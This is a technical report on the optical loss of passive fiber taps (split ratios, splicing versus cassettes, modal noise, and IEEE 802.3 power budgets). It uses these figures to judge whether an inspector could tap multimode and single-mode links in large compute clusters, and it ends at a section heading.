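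Planar waveguide splitters carry light through a channel in a flat glass chip that forks into two or more. Most divide a signal equally among many outputs, as in home broadband networks. The product guide in Thorlabs' *1x2 Graded-Index (GRIN) Multimode, Dual Window Fiber Couplers, Ø50 μm Core* lists these splitters only for single-mode fiber. They have no obvious advantage for a tap that needs two unequal outputs.

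Taps usually use fused couplers on single-mode fiber and thin-film splitters on multimode fiber, and Corning's *Generic Specification for Base 8 Port Tap Module* (2018) requires this. Single-mode fiber has only one path for the light, so a fused coupler divides light of a given wavelength the same way regardless of which laser it comes from. On multimode fiber, a fused coupler divides the light on some paths differently from the light on others.

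Fused couplers can also lose more light than thin-film splitters on multimode fiber. In a 2019 note, Corning lists a live-leg loss of 2.2 dB for a fused multimode 70/30 tap and 1.8 dB for its own thin-film version. For 16 Gb/s Fibre Channel, a storage network standard, the thin-film tap supports 70 m of good multimode fiber, while the note gives no supported distance for the fused tap.

### The loss on each leg

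The loss on either leg depends on its share of the light and on the splitter's excess loss, which is the light that reaches neither output:

loss in dB = −10 log₁₀(share of the light) + excess loss

Cankaya assumes an excess loss of up to 0.2 dB for a good fused splitter. An installer can join the splitter to the link by fusion splicing (melting the fiber ends together), which adds about 0.05 dB of loss per splice. Light on the live leg crosses two splices, one before the splitter and one after it. Light on the monitor leg also crosses two if the installer splices the monitor fiber.

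For a 90/10 tap, the live leg loses:

−10 log₁₀(0.90) + 0.20 + (2 × 0.05) = 0.46 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.76 dB

The monitor leg loses:

−10 log₁₀(0.10) + 0.20 + (2 × 0.05) = 10.00 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 10.30 dB

If 1 mW enters the tap, 0.84 mW continues to the host's receiver and 0.093 mW goes to the inspector. The remaining 0.067 mW is lost in the splitter and the splices. The same calculation for other ratios gives:

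| Split ratio | Live leg, split alone | Monitor leg, split alone | Live leg, spliced tap | Monitor leg, spliced tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.01 dB | 3.01 dB | 3.31 dB | 3.31 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.55 dB | 5.23 dB | 1.85 dB | 5.53 dB |
| 80/20 | 0.97 dB | 6.99 dB | 1.27 dB | 7.29 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.46 dB | 10.00 dB | 0.76 dB | 10.30 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.22 dB | 13.01 dB | 0.52 dB | 13.31 dB |

### Published limits

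Manufacturers guarantee a maximum loss for each leg, and most of these limits are well above the theoretical figures. Profitap allows up to 4.2 dB for its 50/50 multimode tap, compared with 3.01 dB for a perfect splitter. For 70/30 multimode taps, Siemon's *Optical Network Tapping* gives limits of 2.2 dB on the live leg and 5.8 dB on the monitor leg, while Eaton gives 3.0 and 7.0 dB. Multimode 90/10 taps are less common, but Go!Foton's *Thin Film Filter 1x2 Tap Coupler Multimode* (2025) describes a suitable component.

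| Maker | Fiber | Split ratio | Maximum loss, live / monitor | Perfect splitter, live / monitor | Connectors counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitap | Multimode | 50/50 | 4.2 / 4.2 dB | 3.0 / 3.0 dB | Not external ones |
| Corning | Multimode | 50/50 | 3.5 / 3.5 dB | 3.0 / 3.0 dB | No |
| Siemon | Multimode | 70/30 | 2.2 / 5.8 dB | 1.5 / 5.2 dB | No |
| Eaton | Multimode | 70/30 | 3.0 / 7.0 dB | 1.5 / 5.2 dB | Not stated |
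| Go!Foton | Multimode | 90/10 | 1.1 / 12.0 dB | 0.5 / 10.0 dB | Yes |
| Corning | Single-mode | 90/10 | 0.7 / 11.8 dB | 0.5 / 10.0 dB | No |

An individual splitter can lose much less light than its limit allows. A sample test sheet, Thorlabs' *Final Inspection Report*, records losses of 3.35 and 3.33 dB for a 50/50 coupler on OM4, a common grade of multimode fiber. That implies an excess loss of 0.33 dB. Thorlabs measured the coupler without connectors and at room temperature. The sheet gives a test wavelength of 1064 nm, so the losses may differ at the 850 nm used by an SR link.

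A guaranteed loss limit has to cover the worst splitter the manufacturer will ship. Thorlabs accepts any coupler of this type that sends between 45 and 55 percent of the output to each leg. A leg that gets 45 percent loses 3.5 dB from the split alone, and the 0.6 dB that Thorlabs quotes for excess loss brings the total to about 4.1 dB, close to Profitap's limit. The limit also has to hold across the product's temperature range, which is −40 to 85 °C for Go!Foton's multimode splitter.

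Thorlabs points out that no splitter reaches its maximum loss on both legs at once, because an error in the ratio moves light from one leg to the other. If Eaton's tap lost 3.0 dB on one leg and 7.0 dB on the other, 30 percent of the light would have disappeared. An engineer still has to plan each leg for its own worst case.

Small errors in the split ratio affect the monitor leg far more than the live leg. If a 90/10 splitter divides the light 92/8, the live leg gains 0.1 dB and the monitor leg loses 1 dB. This helps explain why Corning's loss limit for a single-mode 90/10 splitter is only about 0.2 dB above the theoretical loss on the live leg but 1.8 dB above it on the monitor leg.

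Connectors account for some of the differences between makers. Siemon lists connector loss separately, at up to 0.20 dB for each multimode MPO connection. A Siemon 70/30 splitter with an MPO connection on each side could lose 2.6 dB on the live leg and 6.2 dB on the monitor leg. Eaton's figures probably include the connectors on its cassette, in which case the gap between the two products is about half what the table shows.

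Siemon also calculates the loss for a complete multimode link with 100 m of fiber. The live path loses up to 3.20 dB: 2.20 dB in the splitter, 0.35 dB in the connectors on the tap module, 0.30 dB in the fiber and 0.35 dB in an ordinary connector module at the other end. The path from the far device to the monitoring equipment loses up to 7.00 dB. Both totals exclude the connections where cables plug into the transceivers, as loss budgets usually do.

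### Why the ratio changes on multimode fiber

In a multimode fiber, low-order modes stay near the center of the core, and high-order modes extend toward its edge. When a manufacturer stretches a fused coupler, the core narrows, and high-order modes leave it first, so they cross to the other fiber more readily. The share of light that reaches the monitor leg therefore depends on how the laser's light is distributed among the modes.

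Suppose a fused coupler diverts 2 percent of the light in low-order modes and 18 percent of the light in high-order modes. (These numbers are only for illustration.) A source that puts half its light in each group gives the monitor leg 10 percent, as the label promises. A laser that puts 80 percent of its light in the low-order modes gives it much less:

(0.80 × 2%) + (0.20 × 18%) = 5.2%

The monitor leg's loss rises from 10 to 12.8 dB, although nobody has changed the splitter.

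In a thin-film splitter, all the modes meet the same coating. DiCon's *Multimode 1x2 Thin Film Optical Coupler* (2017) advertises a tap ratio that does not change with the mode distribution, unlike that of fused couplers. Other designs reduce the dependence on mode distribution but do not remove it. Gooch & Housego's *Modal Insensitive Multimode Fiber Optic Couplers and Optic Splitters* lists a 90/10 coupler with loss limits of 1.3 and 11.5 dB, but warns of slightly higher losses if the test source overfills the fiber.

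The test source also makes catalog figures hard to compare. Laser Components' *Multimode Coupler* (2023) gives limits for fused couplers tested with an LED, which spreads its light widely across the modes. For fiber with a 50-micrometer core, the 95/5 coupler may lose up to 2.4 dB on the live leg and 17.0 dB on the monitor leg. Go!Foton's thin-film 70/30 splitter has a lower live-leg limit of 2.1 dB, even though it diverts six times as much of the light and its figure includes connectors. Light from a VCSEL, the usual laser on multimode links, would probably suffer less loss in the fused coupler than light from an LED. An inspector would need to test any such coupler with the host's type of transceiver before relying on its ratio.

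### Mode-selective loss and modal noise

A component has mode-selective loss when it removes more light from some modes than from others. A slightly misaligned connector does this because it cuts off part of the light near the edge of the core. A fused multimode splitter can also have mode-selective loss on both legs.

Mode-selective loss can make a steady signal flicker, an effect called modal noise. Laser light in different modes interferes and forms a pattern of bright and dark spots, called speckle, across the end of the fiber. The pattern shifts when the fiber vibrates or the laser's wavelength drifts. If a component blocks part of the pattern, the amount of light that gets through changes as the spots move. Eigenmann, of the cabling company Reichle & De Massari, notes that modal noise comes from the signal's interaction with the fiber link, not from an outside source.

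Modal noise could be more serious for PAM4 than for two-level signals because PAM4 has narrower gaps between levels. Engineers express the harm as a penalty, the extra light a receiver needs to keep the same error rate. A power meter does not measure this penalty, so a tap can pass a loss test and still cause more errors than expected. Mission Critical Magazine's *Optical taps and data analytics* makes this point about multimode splitters and recommends measuring bit errors directly.

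The closest published measurements come from a 2018–2019 debate among the engineers writing a 400 Gb/s multimode standard. In *Modal Noise Penalty for PAM4*, King and Dudek (2018) scaled up an earlier model of 10 Gb/s links and estimated a penalty below 0.1 dB for connectors with about 1 dB of mode-selective loss. Two groups then measured larger effects in the laboratory.

In *25 Gbaud PAM-4 transmission and modal noise*, Sun, Parsons and Lingle (2019) sent light from a commercial transceiver through a fiber shaker and then through deliberately misaligned connections with a total loss of 1.5 dB. They measured a penalty of 0.15 to 0.4 dB, but their equipment could resolve only about 0.2 dB, so the smallest values are uncertain. They also tested 150 m of poor-quality fiber, which had a penalty of about 0.5 dB by itself, and found no measurable increase when they added modal noise.

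Castro, Pimpinella and colleagues (2019), in *Modal Noise Measurements with 25G VCSELs*, tested transceivers from three manufacturers with patch cords that contained misaligned splices. They measured the noise on two-level signals and used it to calculate a PAM4 penalty of 0.23 to 0.45 dB at 1.5 dB of connector loss. The results varied a good deal between manufacturers. Some lasers were noisy even with no patch cord in the path, possibly because of mode-selective loss where the laser meets the fiber.

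These experiments used misaligned fibers, not splitters, and signals at about half the symbol rate of a 100 Gb/s lane. *VCSEL-based PAM-4 transmission system emulator* (2026) describes modal noise at the full rate of 53 billion symbols a second as non-negligible even over about 5 m of multimode fiber. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the modal noise that a splitter adds at that rate.

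A thin-film splitter should add little modal noise, since it treats the modes almost equally. Corning's *Optical Tap Module Connectivity Solutions for Network Monitoring* (2023) says that the company's thin-film taps cause no bit-error penalty on multimode links, wherever the installer puts them. This is a manufacturer's claim about its own product, but it has some support from a Corning test in which a 50/50 tap worked on 50 Gb/s PAM4 lanes. Until someone measures modal noise on multimode links with 100 Gb/s lanes, reserving a few tenths of a decibel for it would be prudent.

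### Spliced-in taps and plug-in cassettes

An installer can splice a splitter permanently into the fiber or use a cassette, a small box with connectors on its faces. A cassette placed between two cables adds two connections to the live path. At Cankaya's typical figure of 0.35 dB per MPO connection, they add 0.70 dB of loss, compared with 0.10 dB for two splices. A 90/10 cassette would then lose 1.36 dB on the live path, compared with 0.76 dB for the spliced version.

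That difference is larger than the difference between a 90/10 and a 95/5 split. A 95/5 cassette loses 1.12 dB on the live leg. A spliced 90/10 tap would still deliver more light to the host, and more than twice as much to the inspector.

Many data centers run fiber through panels of connector modules. Replacing one of these with a tap module adds only the splitter's loss, because the link already includes the connector loss. Corning calls this an integrated tap. Alternatively, a factory can splice the splitters into a complete replacement cable whose ends plug directly into the two transceivers.

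Splicing the splitters on site for a pod of 512 eight-lane links would take 24,576 splices, three for each of the 8,192 splitters. Machines that splice a whole ribbon of fibers at once would shorten the work. The installer also has to know which way the light travels in every fiber, because sending light backward through a splitter causes what Corning calls an unacceptably high loss. A technician would have to cut out a splitter that was spliced in backward, but can correct a cassette by moving cables.

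Splices protect against tampering better than connectors do. Anyone can unplug a connector and plug it back in within seconds without leaving a mark, but removing a spliced splitter means cutting the fiber, and the repair is visible on inspection. Cassettes would need seals or locked housings. Cankaya's proposal already assumes tamper-evident enclosures and cameras around the inspector's equipment, and these could also cover cassettes.

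A technician can swap a cassette in minutes without special tools, while repairing a failed splice requires a splicing machine and interrupts the link for longer. If the host and the inspector both have to watch the work, waiting for them could take longer than the repair. However, cassettes use connectors, which get dirty, and each connector in the live path is another possible point of failure.

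Faults on the monitor side are less disruptive with either design. According to Cubro's *400Gbit SR8 TAP* (2024), the link keeps all its traffic even if someone damages the monitor ports. Corning says an operator who installs integrated taps from the start can connect monitoring equipment later without interrupting the network. The inspector could therefore use a connector on the monitor leg even if the live leg has only splices. The connector would reduce the inspector's own light by roughly 0.3 dB.

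### Why commercial taps split evenly and inspectors would not

Siemon reports that 50/50 is the most common split ratio because it suits links faster than 10 Gb/s, while buyers mostly use 70/30 on short links at 1 to 10 Gb/s. Corning's *Network Performance* describes 50/50 as acceptable for most Ethernet links and suggests 70/30 or 80/20 for some Fibre Channel links. Cubro sells its 400 Gb/s SR8 tap only as 50/50, "to make optimal use of available optical budget."

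An even split makes sense when both receivers are alike. A company's monitoring equipment usually has the same kind of transceiver as the link, so it needs about as much light. Any other ratio would leave one receiver with less than half the light. The company also chooses which links to tap and can avoid weak ones.

An inspector would have to tap thousands of links that the host depends on, and the host has little reason to accept a loss of 3 dB or more on each. Cankaya proposes dedicated receivers for the inspector that can work with less light than ordinary transceivers, and with random sampling the inspector needs only a few of them. It is therefore cheaper to put the larger loss on the monitor leg, where better equipment can compensate for some of it.

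The benefit to the host shrinks quickly as the split becomes more uneven. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 reduces loss on the live leg by 2.55 dB and increases loss on the monitor leg by 7 dB. Moving from 90/10 to 95/5 reduces loss on the live leg by only another 0.23 dB and adds 3 dB on the monitor leg. Cankaya nevertheless leans toward 95/5 where the inspector can still read the signal, because some links in any large cluster are already weak and even a small loss could make them fail.

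Inspectors can buy 90/10 taps off the shelf for single-mode links. For multimode links, Corning's 2023 range offers only 50/50 and 70/30 taps, so an inspector who wanted 90/10 would probably have to order thin-film components, such as Go!Foton's, and have a manufacturer assemble them into taps with 8 or 16 fibers.

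## How much loss the standards allow on multimode and single-mode links

A spliced 90/10 tap adds about 0.76 dB of loss to the host's link. The link can tolerate this only if the total loss, including that of the fiber and connectors, stays within what the Ethernet standards allow between two transceivers. The limit is 3 dB on 500 m single-mode links and just under 2 dB on multimode links. On a link with patch panels, the connectors alone can account for half of the limit or more.

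### How a power budget adds up

IEEE 802.3, the group that writes the Ethernet standards, wants any compliant transmitter to work with any compliant receiver. For each type of link it sets a power budget, the gap in decibels between the weakest permitted transmitter and the weakest signal a receiver must handle. The budget has two parts:

power budget = channel insertion loss + allocation for penalties

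Channel insertion loss is the total loss from the fiber, connectors, splices and any tap between the two transceivers. The allocation for penalties covers defects in the signal. A laser takes time to move between light levels, its output is noisy, and pulses spread as they travel, so a receiver needs more light than it would for a perfect signal. Engineers measure most of this difference as TDECQ (transmitter and dispersion eye closure quaternary), the extra light in decibels that a standard test receiver would need.

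Murty and Dolfi (2020), in *Baseline Proposal for 100 Gb/s per Lane Optical PMDs*, drew up a budget for multimode lanes of 100 Gb/s. Murty (2020), in *Items from the 100G MMF Link Baseline*, then raised one of the penalties for the 100 m version by 0.1 dB. In the revised budget, the weakest permitted transmitter with the worst permitted signal has an OMA of 0.2 dBm. The losses and penalties bring this down to:

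0.2 dBm − 1.9 dB (channel) − 0.2 dB (other penalties) − 4.5 dB (TDECQ) = −6.4 dBm

A receiver must read a perfect signal at −6.4 dBm. The link's power budget is 6.6 dB, with 1.9 dB for channel loss and 4.7 dB for penalties. Even with every part at its limit, the link should have a pre-FEC bit error rate below 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about one wrong bit in 4,000.

Murty, Dolfi and Welch give these budgets for the main types of link:

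| Link | Rate per lane | Longest distance | Power budget | Channel insertion loss | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s SR8 (older type) | 50 Gb/s | 100 m | 6.5 dB | 1.9 dB | 4.6 dB |
| 400 Gb/s SR4 and 800 Gb/s SR8, 100 m version | 100 Gb/s | 100 m | 6.6 dB | 1.9 dB | 4.7 dB |
| 400 Gb/s SR4 and 800 Gb/s SR8, 50 m version | 100 Gb/s | 50 m | 6.3 dB | 1.7 dB | 4.6 dB |
| 800 Gb/s DR8 | 100 Gb/s | 500 m | 6.5 dB | 3.0 dB | 3.5 dB |
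| 800 Gb/s DR8, 2 km version | 100 Gb/s | 2 km | 7.8 dB | 4.0 dB | 3.8 dB |

The figures for the older SR8 are for a single 50 Gb/s lane. They should hold for all eight lanes, because the published standard, IEEE 802.3cm (2020), specifies the single-lane type and SR8 in the same clause. Welch based the DR8 budget on the standard for 400 Gb/s DR4, so DR4 should also have a channel limit of 3.0 dB. Cankaya notes that the DR4 limit falls to 2.7 dB if the connectors reflect too much light.

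Some of these numbers changed slightly between proposal and publication. For a 50 m module, Juniper lists a minimum launch power of −4.6 dBm and a minimum received power of −6.3 dBm from the published multimode standard, IEEE 802.3db-2022. This leaves 1.7 dB for the channel, the same as in the proposal. The largest signal penalty Juniper lists is 4.4 dB, compared with 4.5 dB in the proposal. For the 100 m version, a comment filed with IEEE 802.3 (2021) proposed launch and receive limits 1.8 dB apart, so the final channel limit may be 1.8 dB instead of 1.9 dB.

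IEEE calls the 50 m version VR and the 100 m version SR, but NVIDIA sells multimode modules with a 50 m reach as SR4. It is therefore safer to plan an NVIDIA cluster with 1.7 dB.

### Why the penalty allocation cannot pay for a tap

Penalties make up more than half of every multimode budget and of the 500 m single-mode budget, and that part may not be available for a tap. A 6.5 dB budget may therefore not have room for a spliced 50/50 tap, even though the tap takes only about 3.3 dB.

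This is because a manufacturer whose transmitter produces a cleaner signal may launch less light. Welch's limits for 800 Gb/s DR8 work like this:

| TDECQ of the signal | Weakest permitted transmitter (OMA) | Weakest signal the receiver must read (OMA) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 dB | −0.8 dBm | −3.9 dBm | 3.1 dB |
| 2.4 dB | 0.2 dBm | −2.9 dBm | 3.1 dB |
| 3.4 dB | 1.2 dBm | −1.9 dBm | 3.1 dB |

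The transmitter may be 1 dB weaker for each decibel the signal improves. The gap stays at 3.1 dB, with 3.0 dB for the channel and 0.1 dB for penalties that TDECQ leaves out. If a tap pushes the channel loss well past 3.0 dB, the link can fail even though both modules meet the standard.

Below a TDECQ of 1.4 dB, a cleaner signal no longer lowers the minimum launch power, which stays at −0.8 dBm, so a little margin may be left over. Many modules also launch more light than required. This extra margin is real, but it is specific to each pair of modules, and the host has to measure it. Murty and Dolfi note that the penalties are used only to calculate the budget. IEEE does not require manufacturers to test each one separately.

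Short multimode links are a partial exception. Much of their TDECQ allowance is for pulse spreading along the fiber, which the test simulates with a filter. Murty and Dolfi set the filter at 15 GHz for the 100 m version and 21 GHz for the 50 m version, because longer fiber spreads the pulses more. A 10 m link spreads them less than either filter does, so the receiver probably needs less light than budgeted. Still, the proposal lists the additional loss allowed on OM4 fiber as zero.

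Comparing total budgets across generations can also mislead, because a larger budget does not always allow more channel loss. A draft for 40 Gb/s multimode links from IEEE 802.3 (2010), with 10 Gb/s lanes, had a budget of 8.3 dB at 100 m. That is 1.7 dB more than at 100 Gb/s per lane, but both allowed 1.9 dB of channel loss. The channel limit also stayed the same when lanes went from 50 to 100 Gb/s. The faster receivers needed 1.5 dB more light, and the proposal required the transmitters to supply it.

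### Where the channel loss goes

Murty and Dolfi arrive at the multimode limit by adding 1.5 dB for connectors and splices to the loss of the fiber, at 3.5 dB per kilometer:

100 m: 1.5 dB + (0.1 km × 3.5 dB/km) = 1.85 dB, which rounds to 1.9 dB

50 m: 1.5 dB + (0.05 km × 3.5 dB/km) = 1.68 dB, which rounds to 1.7 dB

Connectors therefore get about four-fifths or more of the allowance. The 1.5 dB would cover four connections at 0.37 dB each, leaving nothing for a tap. Network designers have long traded connector loss against distance. The 2010 draft allowed 40 Gb/s links to run 150 m on OM4 instead of 100 m, but only if connections and splices lost no more than 1 dB in total.

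Single-mode fiber loses far less than multimode. Cankaya uses 0.4 dB per kilometer, near the middle of the range of 0.365 to 0.447 dB that a presentation to IEEE 802.3 (2023) gives for cabled fiber at similar wavelengths. At that rate, 500 m of fiber loses 0.2 dB, which leaves 2.8 dB of the 3 dB DR limit for all other losses. That can be too little in a building with many patch panels. A presentation to IEEE 802.3 (2014) estimated that patched single-mode links of 500 m would need at least 3.91 dB, nearly 1 dB more than the DR limit.

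For multimode fiber, Cankaya uses a loss of 3.0 dB/km, between the typical 2.3 dB/km and IEEE's planning figure of 3.5 dB/km. The choice hardly matters at these distances, because over 50 m the highest and lowest figures differ by 0.06 dB, much less than the loss of a single connector.

The number of connectors matters much more. Cankaya assigns a typical loss of 0.35 dB to each mating, the point where two fiber ends meet in a connector. A cable that runs directly between two transceivers has two matings, one at each end. NVIDIA's reference design has four because the link also passes through a patch panel near the server and another near the switch.

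### Four worked links

Suppose a multimode SR8 link is 50 m long and a single-mode DR4 link is 500 m long. Using Cankaya's component losses and channel limits of 1.9 and 3.0 dB, the room left for a tap is:

SR8, direct: 1.90 − 0.15 (fiber) − 0.70 (two matings) = 1.05 dB

SR8, patch panels: 1.90 − 0.15 − 1.40 (four matings) = 0.35 dB

DR4, direct: 3.00 − 0.20 − 0.70 = 2.10 dB

DR4, patch panels: 3.00 − 0.20 − 1.40 = 1.40 dB

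Subtracting the live-leg loss of a spliced tap gives the room that remains. A negative number means that the link exceeds the channel limit.

| Split ratio | Tap loss | SR8, direct | SR8, patch panels | DR4, direct | DR4, patch panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.31 dB | −2.26 dB | −2.96 dB | −1.21 dB | −1.91 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.85 dB | −0.80 dB | −1.50 dB | 0.25 dB | −0.45 dB |
| 80/20 | 1.27 dB | −0.22 dB | −0.92 dB | 0.83 dB | 0.13 dB |
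| 90/10 | 0.76 dB | 0.29 dB | −0.41 dB | 1.34 dB | 0.64 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.52 dB | 0.53 dB | −0.17 dB | 1.58 dB | 0.88 dB |

In Cankaya's feasibility table, a tap is feasible if at least 1.5 dB of margin remains, marginal if 0.5 to 1.5 dB remains, and infeasible below that. Some reserve is sensible because connectors get dirty, lasers weaken with age, and a multimode splitter may add a few tenths of a decibel of modal noise. Cankaya chose the exact thresholds, which are not part of any standard.

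Cankaya concludes that a multimode tap is feasible only at 95/5 with direct cabling, and a single-mode tap at 90/10 or 95/5 with either kind of cabling. The worked links support this only if "feasible" includes cases rated marginal on the scale. The multimode link passes by 0.03 dB. The patched single-mode link has 0.64 or 0.88 dB left, and even with no fiber, a 95/5 tap would leave it with only 1.08 dB. Only one case in the table, the direct single-mode link with a 95/5 tap, has the full 1.5 dB. An 80/20 tap on the same link is also marginal, although Cankaya's summary omits it.

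The one multimode case that passes also depends on the 1.9 dB limit. If the limit for 100 m modules is 1.8 dB instead, a 95/5 tap leaves 0.43 dB. With the 1.7 dB limit for 50 m modules, it leaves 0.33 dB. Both are below Cankaya's threshold, though the link would still meet the standard.

Plug-in cassettes lose 1.36 dB at a 90/10 split and 1.12 dB at 95/5, which exceeds the loss budget of the direct multimode link. On the single-mode link with patch panels, they leave 0.04 dB of margin at 90/10 and 0.28 dB at 95/5.

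The standards' loss limits rule out a 50/50 tap on all four links. Cubro and Profitap still sell them for 400 Gb/s SR8, where the split alone loses more light than the standard allows for the whole channel. These taps can work only where the transceivers perform better than the standard's worst case, and an inspector can't assume that for every link in a cluster.

### Better connectors, shorter runs and a different count

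The best MPO connectors lose less than Cankaya's 0.35 dB. Siemon's limit for a multimode MPO connection is 0.20 dB, and the next table uses the same figure for single-mode connections, which may be a little optimistic. The short runs are 10 m of multimode fiber and 50 m of single-mode fiber. Each cell gives the remaining loss margin with a 90/10 tap, then with a 95/5 tap.

| Link | Original case | 0.20 dB connectors | Short run | Both |
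|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR8, direct | 0.29 / 0.53 dB | 0.59 / 0.83 dB | 0.41 / 0.65 dB | 0.71 / 0.95 dB |
| SR8, patch panels | −0.41 / −0.17 dB | 0.19 / 0.43 dB | −0.29 / −0.05 dB | 0.31 / 0.55 dB |
| DR4, direct | 1.34 / 1.58 dB | 1.64 / 1.88 dB | 1.52 / 1.76 dB | 1.82 / 2.06 dB |
| DR4, patch panels | 0.64 / 0.88 dB | 1.24 / 1.48 dB | 0.82 / 1.06 dB | 1.42 / 1.66 dB |

Better connectors help much more than shorter fiber. On the patched links they recover 0.60 dB, nearly enough to offset the loss of a 90/10 tap. Cutting a multimode run from 50 m to 10 m recovers 0.12 dB, though this figure excludes any benefit from cleaner pulses. With both changes, a 95/5 tap on a patched multimode link just passes if the limit is 1.9 dB but still fails if it is 1.7 dB.

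Low-loss connectors stay low-loss only if they are kept clean. A speck of dust on one fiber of an MPO connector can raise the loss on that fiber alone, but a parallel link needs all its lanes. A host relying on 0.20 dB connectors would therefore have to clean and inspect them whenever someone unplugs a cable.

How the designer counts connectors matters even more. Cankaya includes the matings at the two transceivers, but loss budgets usually leave them out because the module specifications already account for them. A tester measures launch power at the far end of a short cord plugged into the transmitter, so the result already includes the loss at that plug. The receiver's limits likewise apply to the light in the fiber just before it enters the module.

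Leaving out those two matings gives each link another 0.70 dB. The patched links then have as much room as the direct links had under Cankaya's count, and the direct links have no matings to subtract at all:

| Split ratio | SR8, direct | SR8, patch panels | DR4, direct | DR4, patch panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | −1.56 dB | −2.26 dB | −0.51 dB | −1.21 dB |
| 70/30 | −0.10 dB | −0.80 dB | 0.95 dB | 0.25 dB |
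| 80/20 | 0.48 dB | −0.22 dB | 1.53 dB | 0.83 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.99 dB | 0.29 dB | 2.04 dB | 1.34 dB |
| 95/5 | 1.23 dB | 0.53 dB | 2.28 dB | 1.58 dB |

By this count, a 90/10 tap on a direct multimode link is marginal instead of infeasible, and it stays marginal under the 1.7 dB limit, with 0.79 dB left. Cankaya therefore looks somewhat too pessimistic about multimode links. However, the extra 0.70 dB does provide a reserve, because 0.35 dB is a typical connector loss and some connectors in any large cluster will lose more. Patched multimode links remain difficult to tap whether or not the extra 0.70 dB is counted.

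### Ways to gain room

Replacing a patched link with a direct cable removes two connector matings and recovers 0.70 dB. If the new cable has 90/10 splitters spliced in at the factory, the link loses 0.06 dB more than the original untapped link. With 95/5 splitters, it loses 0.18 dB less. This may be the best option for multimode links because the host can keep its transceivers and fiber type.

Replacing patch panels with direct cables would make a large network harder to manage. Technicians can move a link at a panel with a short cord, while a direct cable has to run the whole way from server to switch. In an existing cluster, someone would have to pull thousands of new cables through crowded trays. The host of a new cluster could plan for direct cables from the start.

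**2 km modules on short links.** The 2 km version of DR8 has a channel limit of 4.0 dB instead of 3.0 dB. With this version on a patched 500 m link, a 90/10 tap would leave 1.64 dB and an 80/20 tap 1.13 dB by Cankaya's count. In Welch's proposal, the 2 km transmitters launch at least 0.7 dB more light and the receivers can read a signal 0.6 dB weaker. Larger penalties take up 0.3 dB of this combined 1.3 dB, and the channel gets the other 1.0 dB.

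The two versions use the same wavelengths and signaling rate, so a host might upgrade only one end of a link. The 2 km module's stronger transmitter would add 0.7 dB of margin for outgoing traffic, and its better receiver would add 0.6 dB for incoming traffic. Both versions have the same maximum launch power, which is no higher than the receivers can accept, so a 2 km module should not overload the receiver at the other end of a short cable.

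A 2 km version of DR4 should be easier to obtain than a special-purpose part. Welch describes it as already in wide use at large cloud operators, and manufacturers can also sort modules from one production line by performance and sell the better ones for the longer reach. Multimode links have no similar option, and the choice there is between 1.7 and roughly 1.9 dB of allowed loss.

Replacing multimode fiber with single-mode raises the channel limit from 1.9 to 3.0 dB and reduces the fiber loss. A patched 50 m link that couldn't take any tap on multimode would have 0.82 dB left after a 90/10 tap on single-mode, or 1.82 dB with 2 km modules. Cankaya estimates that single-mode would add about 0.1 percent to the total cost of a data center if the host chose it when buying the equipment, and about 1 percent as a full retrofit. If traffic crosses several tiers of switches, only one tier has to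 change to single-mode.

Cankaya considers supply a bigger obstacle than cost. Converting one tier takes two single-mode transceivers per GPU. Cankaya quotes an estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs, so converting all of them would take about 30 million transceivers. Cankaya's total of 200 million is higher because it covers the roughly 100 million H100 equivalents expected by 2027. Both totals assume that every cluster needs the change, but some already use single-mode fiber. Manufacturers shipped just over 20 million 400 and 800 Gb/s modules of all types in 2024.

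### What 200 Gb/s lanes change

The next generation doubles the rate of each lane to 200 Gb/s, so an 800 Gb/s DR link needs four lanes instead of eight, and an inspector needs eight splitters instead of 16. The single-mode rules are in IEEE P802.3dj, which was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. *IEEE P802.3dj Task Force Closing Report* (D'Ambrosia, 2026) recorded a request in July to extend the project. On August 17, D'Ambrosia reported that a repeat ballot on the draft had closed two days earlier with 86 percent approval and 185 comments. *The race to 1.6T* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that the standard could be final before the end of the year. *IEEE P802.3dj Sept 2026 Session* (IEEE 802.3, 2026) lists the proposals for resolving the comments, several of them about how to measure TDECQ, and shows no final approval as of late October.

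Raising the lane speed from 100 to 200 Gb/s does not seem to reduce the loss allowed in the channel. In a 2025 draft, the 800 Gb/s FR4 link, with 200 Gb/s on each wavelength, had a power budget of 7.9 dB, including 3.9 dB for penalties. That leaves 4.0 dB for the channel, the same as the 2 km version of DR8 at 100 Gb/s per lane. If the 500 m types follow the same pattern, they will keep their 3.0 dB limit, and the single-mode results for 90/10 and 95/5 taps will still hold.

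A dispute over that draft also shows why a smaller penalty does not create room for a tap. An extra correction step added to the test receiver had lowered the measured TDECQ by 0.5 to 1.0 dB. According to the IEEE 802.3 comment record, engineer Ali Ghiasi proposed cutting the FR4 penalties and the power budget by 0.4 dB each. The group rejected the change, which would have let manufacturers use weaker lasers or less sensitive receivers but kept the channel limit at 4.0 dB.

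Using 2 km modules on short links becomes harder at 200 Gb/s per lane. According to another comment filed with IEEE 802.3, the 2 km types need an extra layer of error correction, called an inner FEC, that the 500 m types lack. A 500 m module could not read that signal unless it also supported the inner FEC, so the host would have to upgrade both ends together. The inspector's receiver would also need to decode the inner FEC.

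The standard for 200 Gb/s multimode lanes is further from completion. A separate project, P802.3ds, was at draft 1.2 in September 2026, and IEEE 802.3's *Meeting Materials* (2026) list values that the engineers had yet to decide. An operator building with 200 Gb/s lanes before the standard is finished will probably choose copper or single-mode fiber.

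## How much margin real transceivers have

The standards' loss limits rule out 50/50 taps on 400 Gb/s parallel links, but Profitap and Cubro sell them for SR8, and NEOX Networks' *Modular 40G/100G/200G/400G Fiber/Fibre TAP* recommends a 50/50 split for parallel single-mode links. Keysight's *Quick Reference Guide to Taps*, however, lists a parallel single-mode tap for speeds up to 400 Gb/s only with a 70/30 split, with losses of 2.6 and 6.4 dB.

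Passive optical taps on these links rely on transceivers that perform better than the worst case the standards allow, so an inspector needs to know how much better real transceivers perform, and how consistently.

### Guaranteed and typical performance

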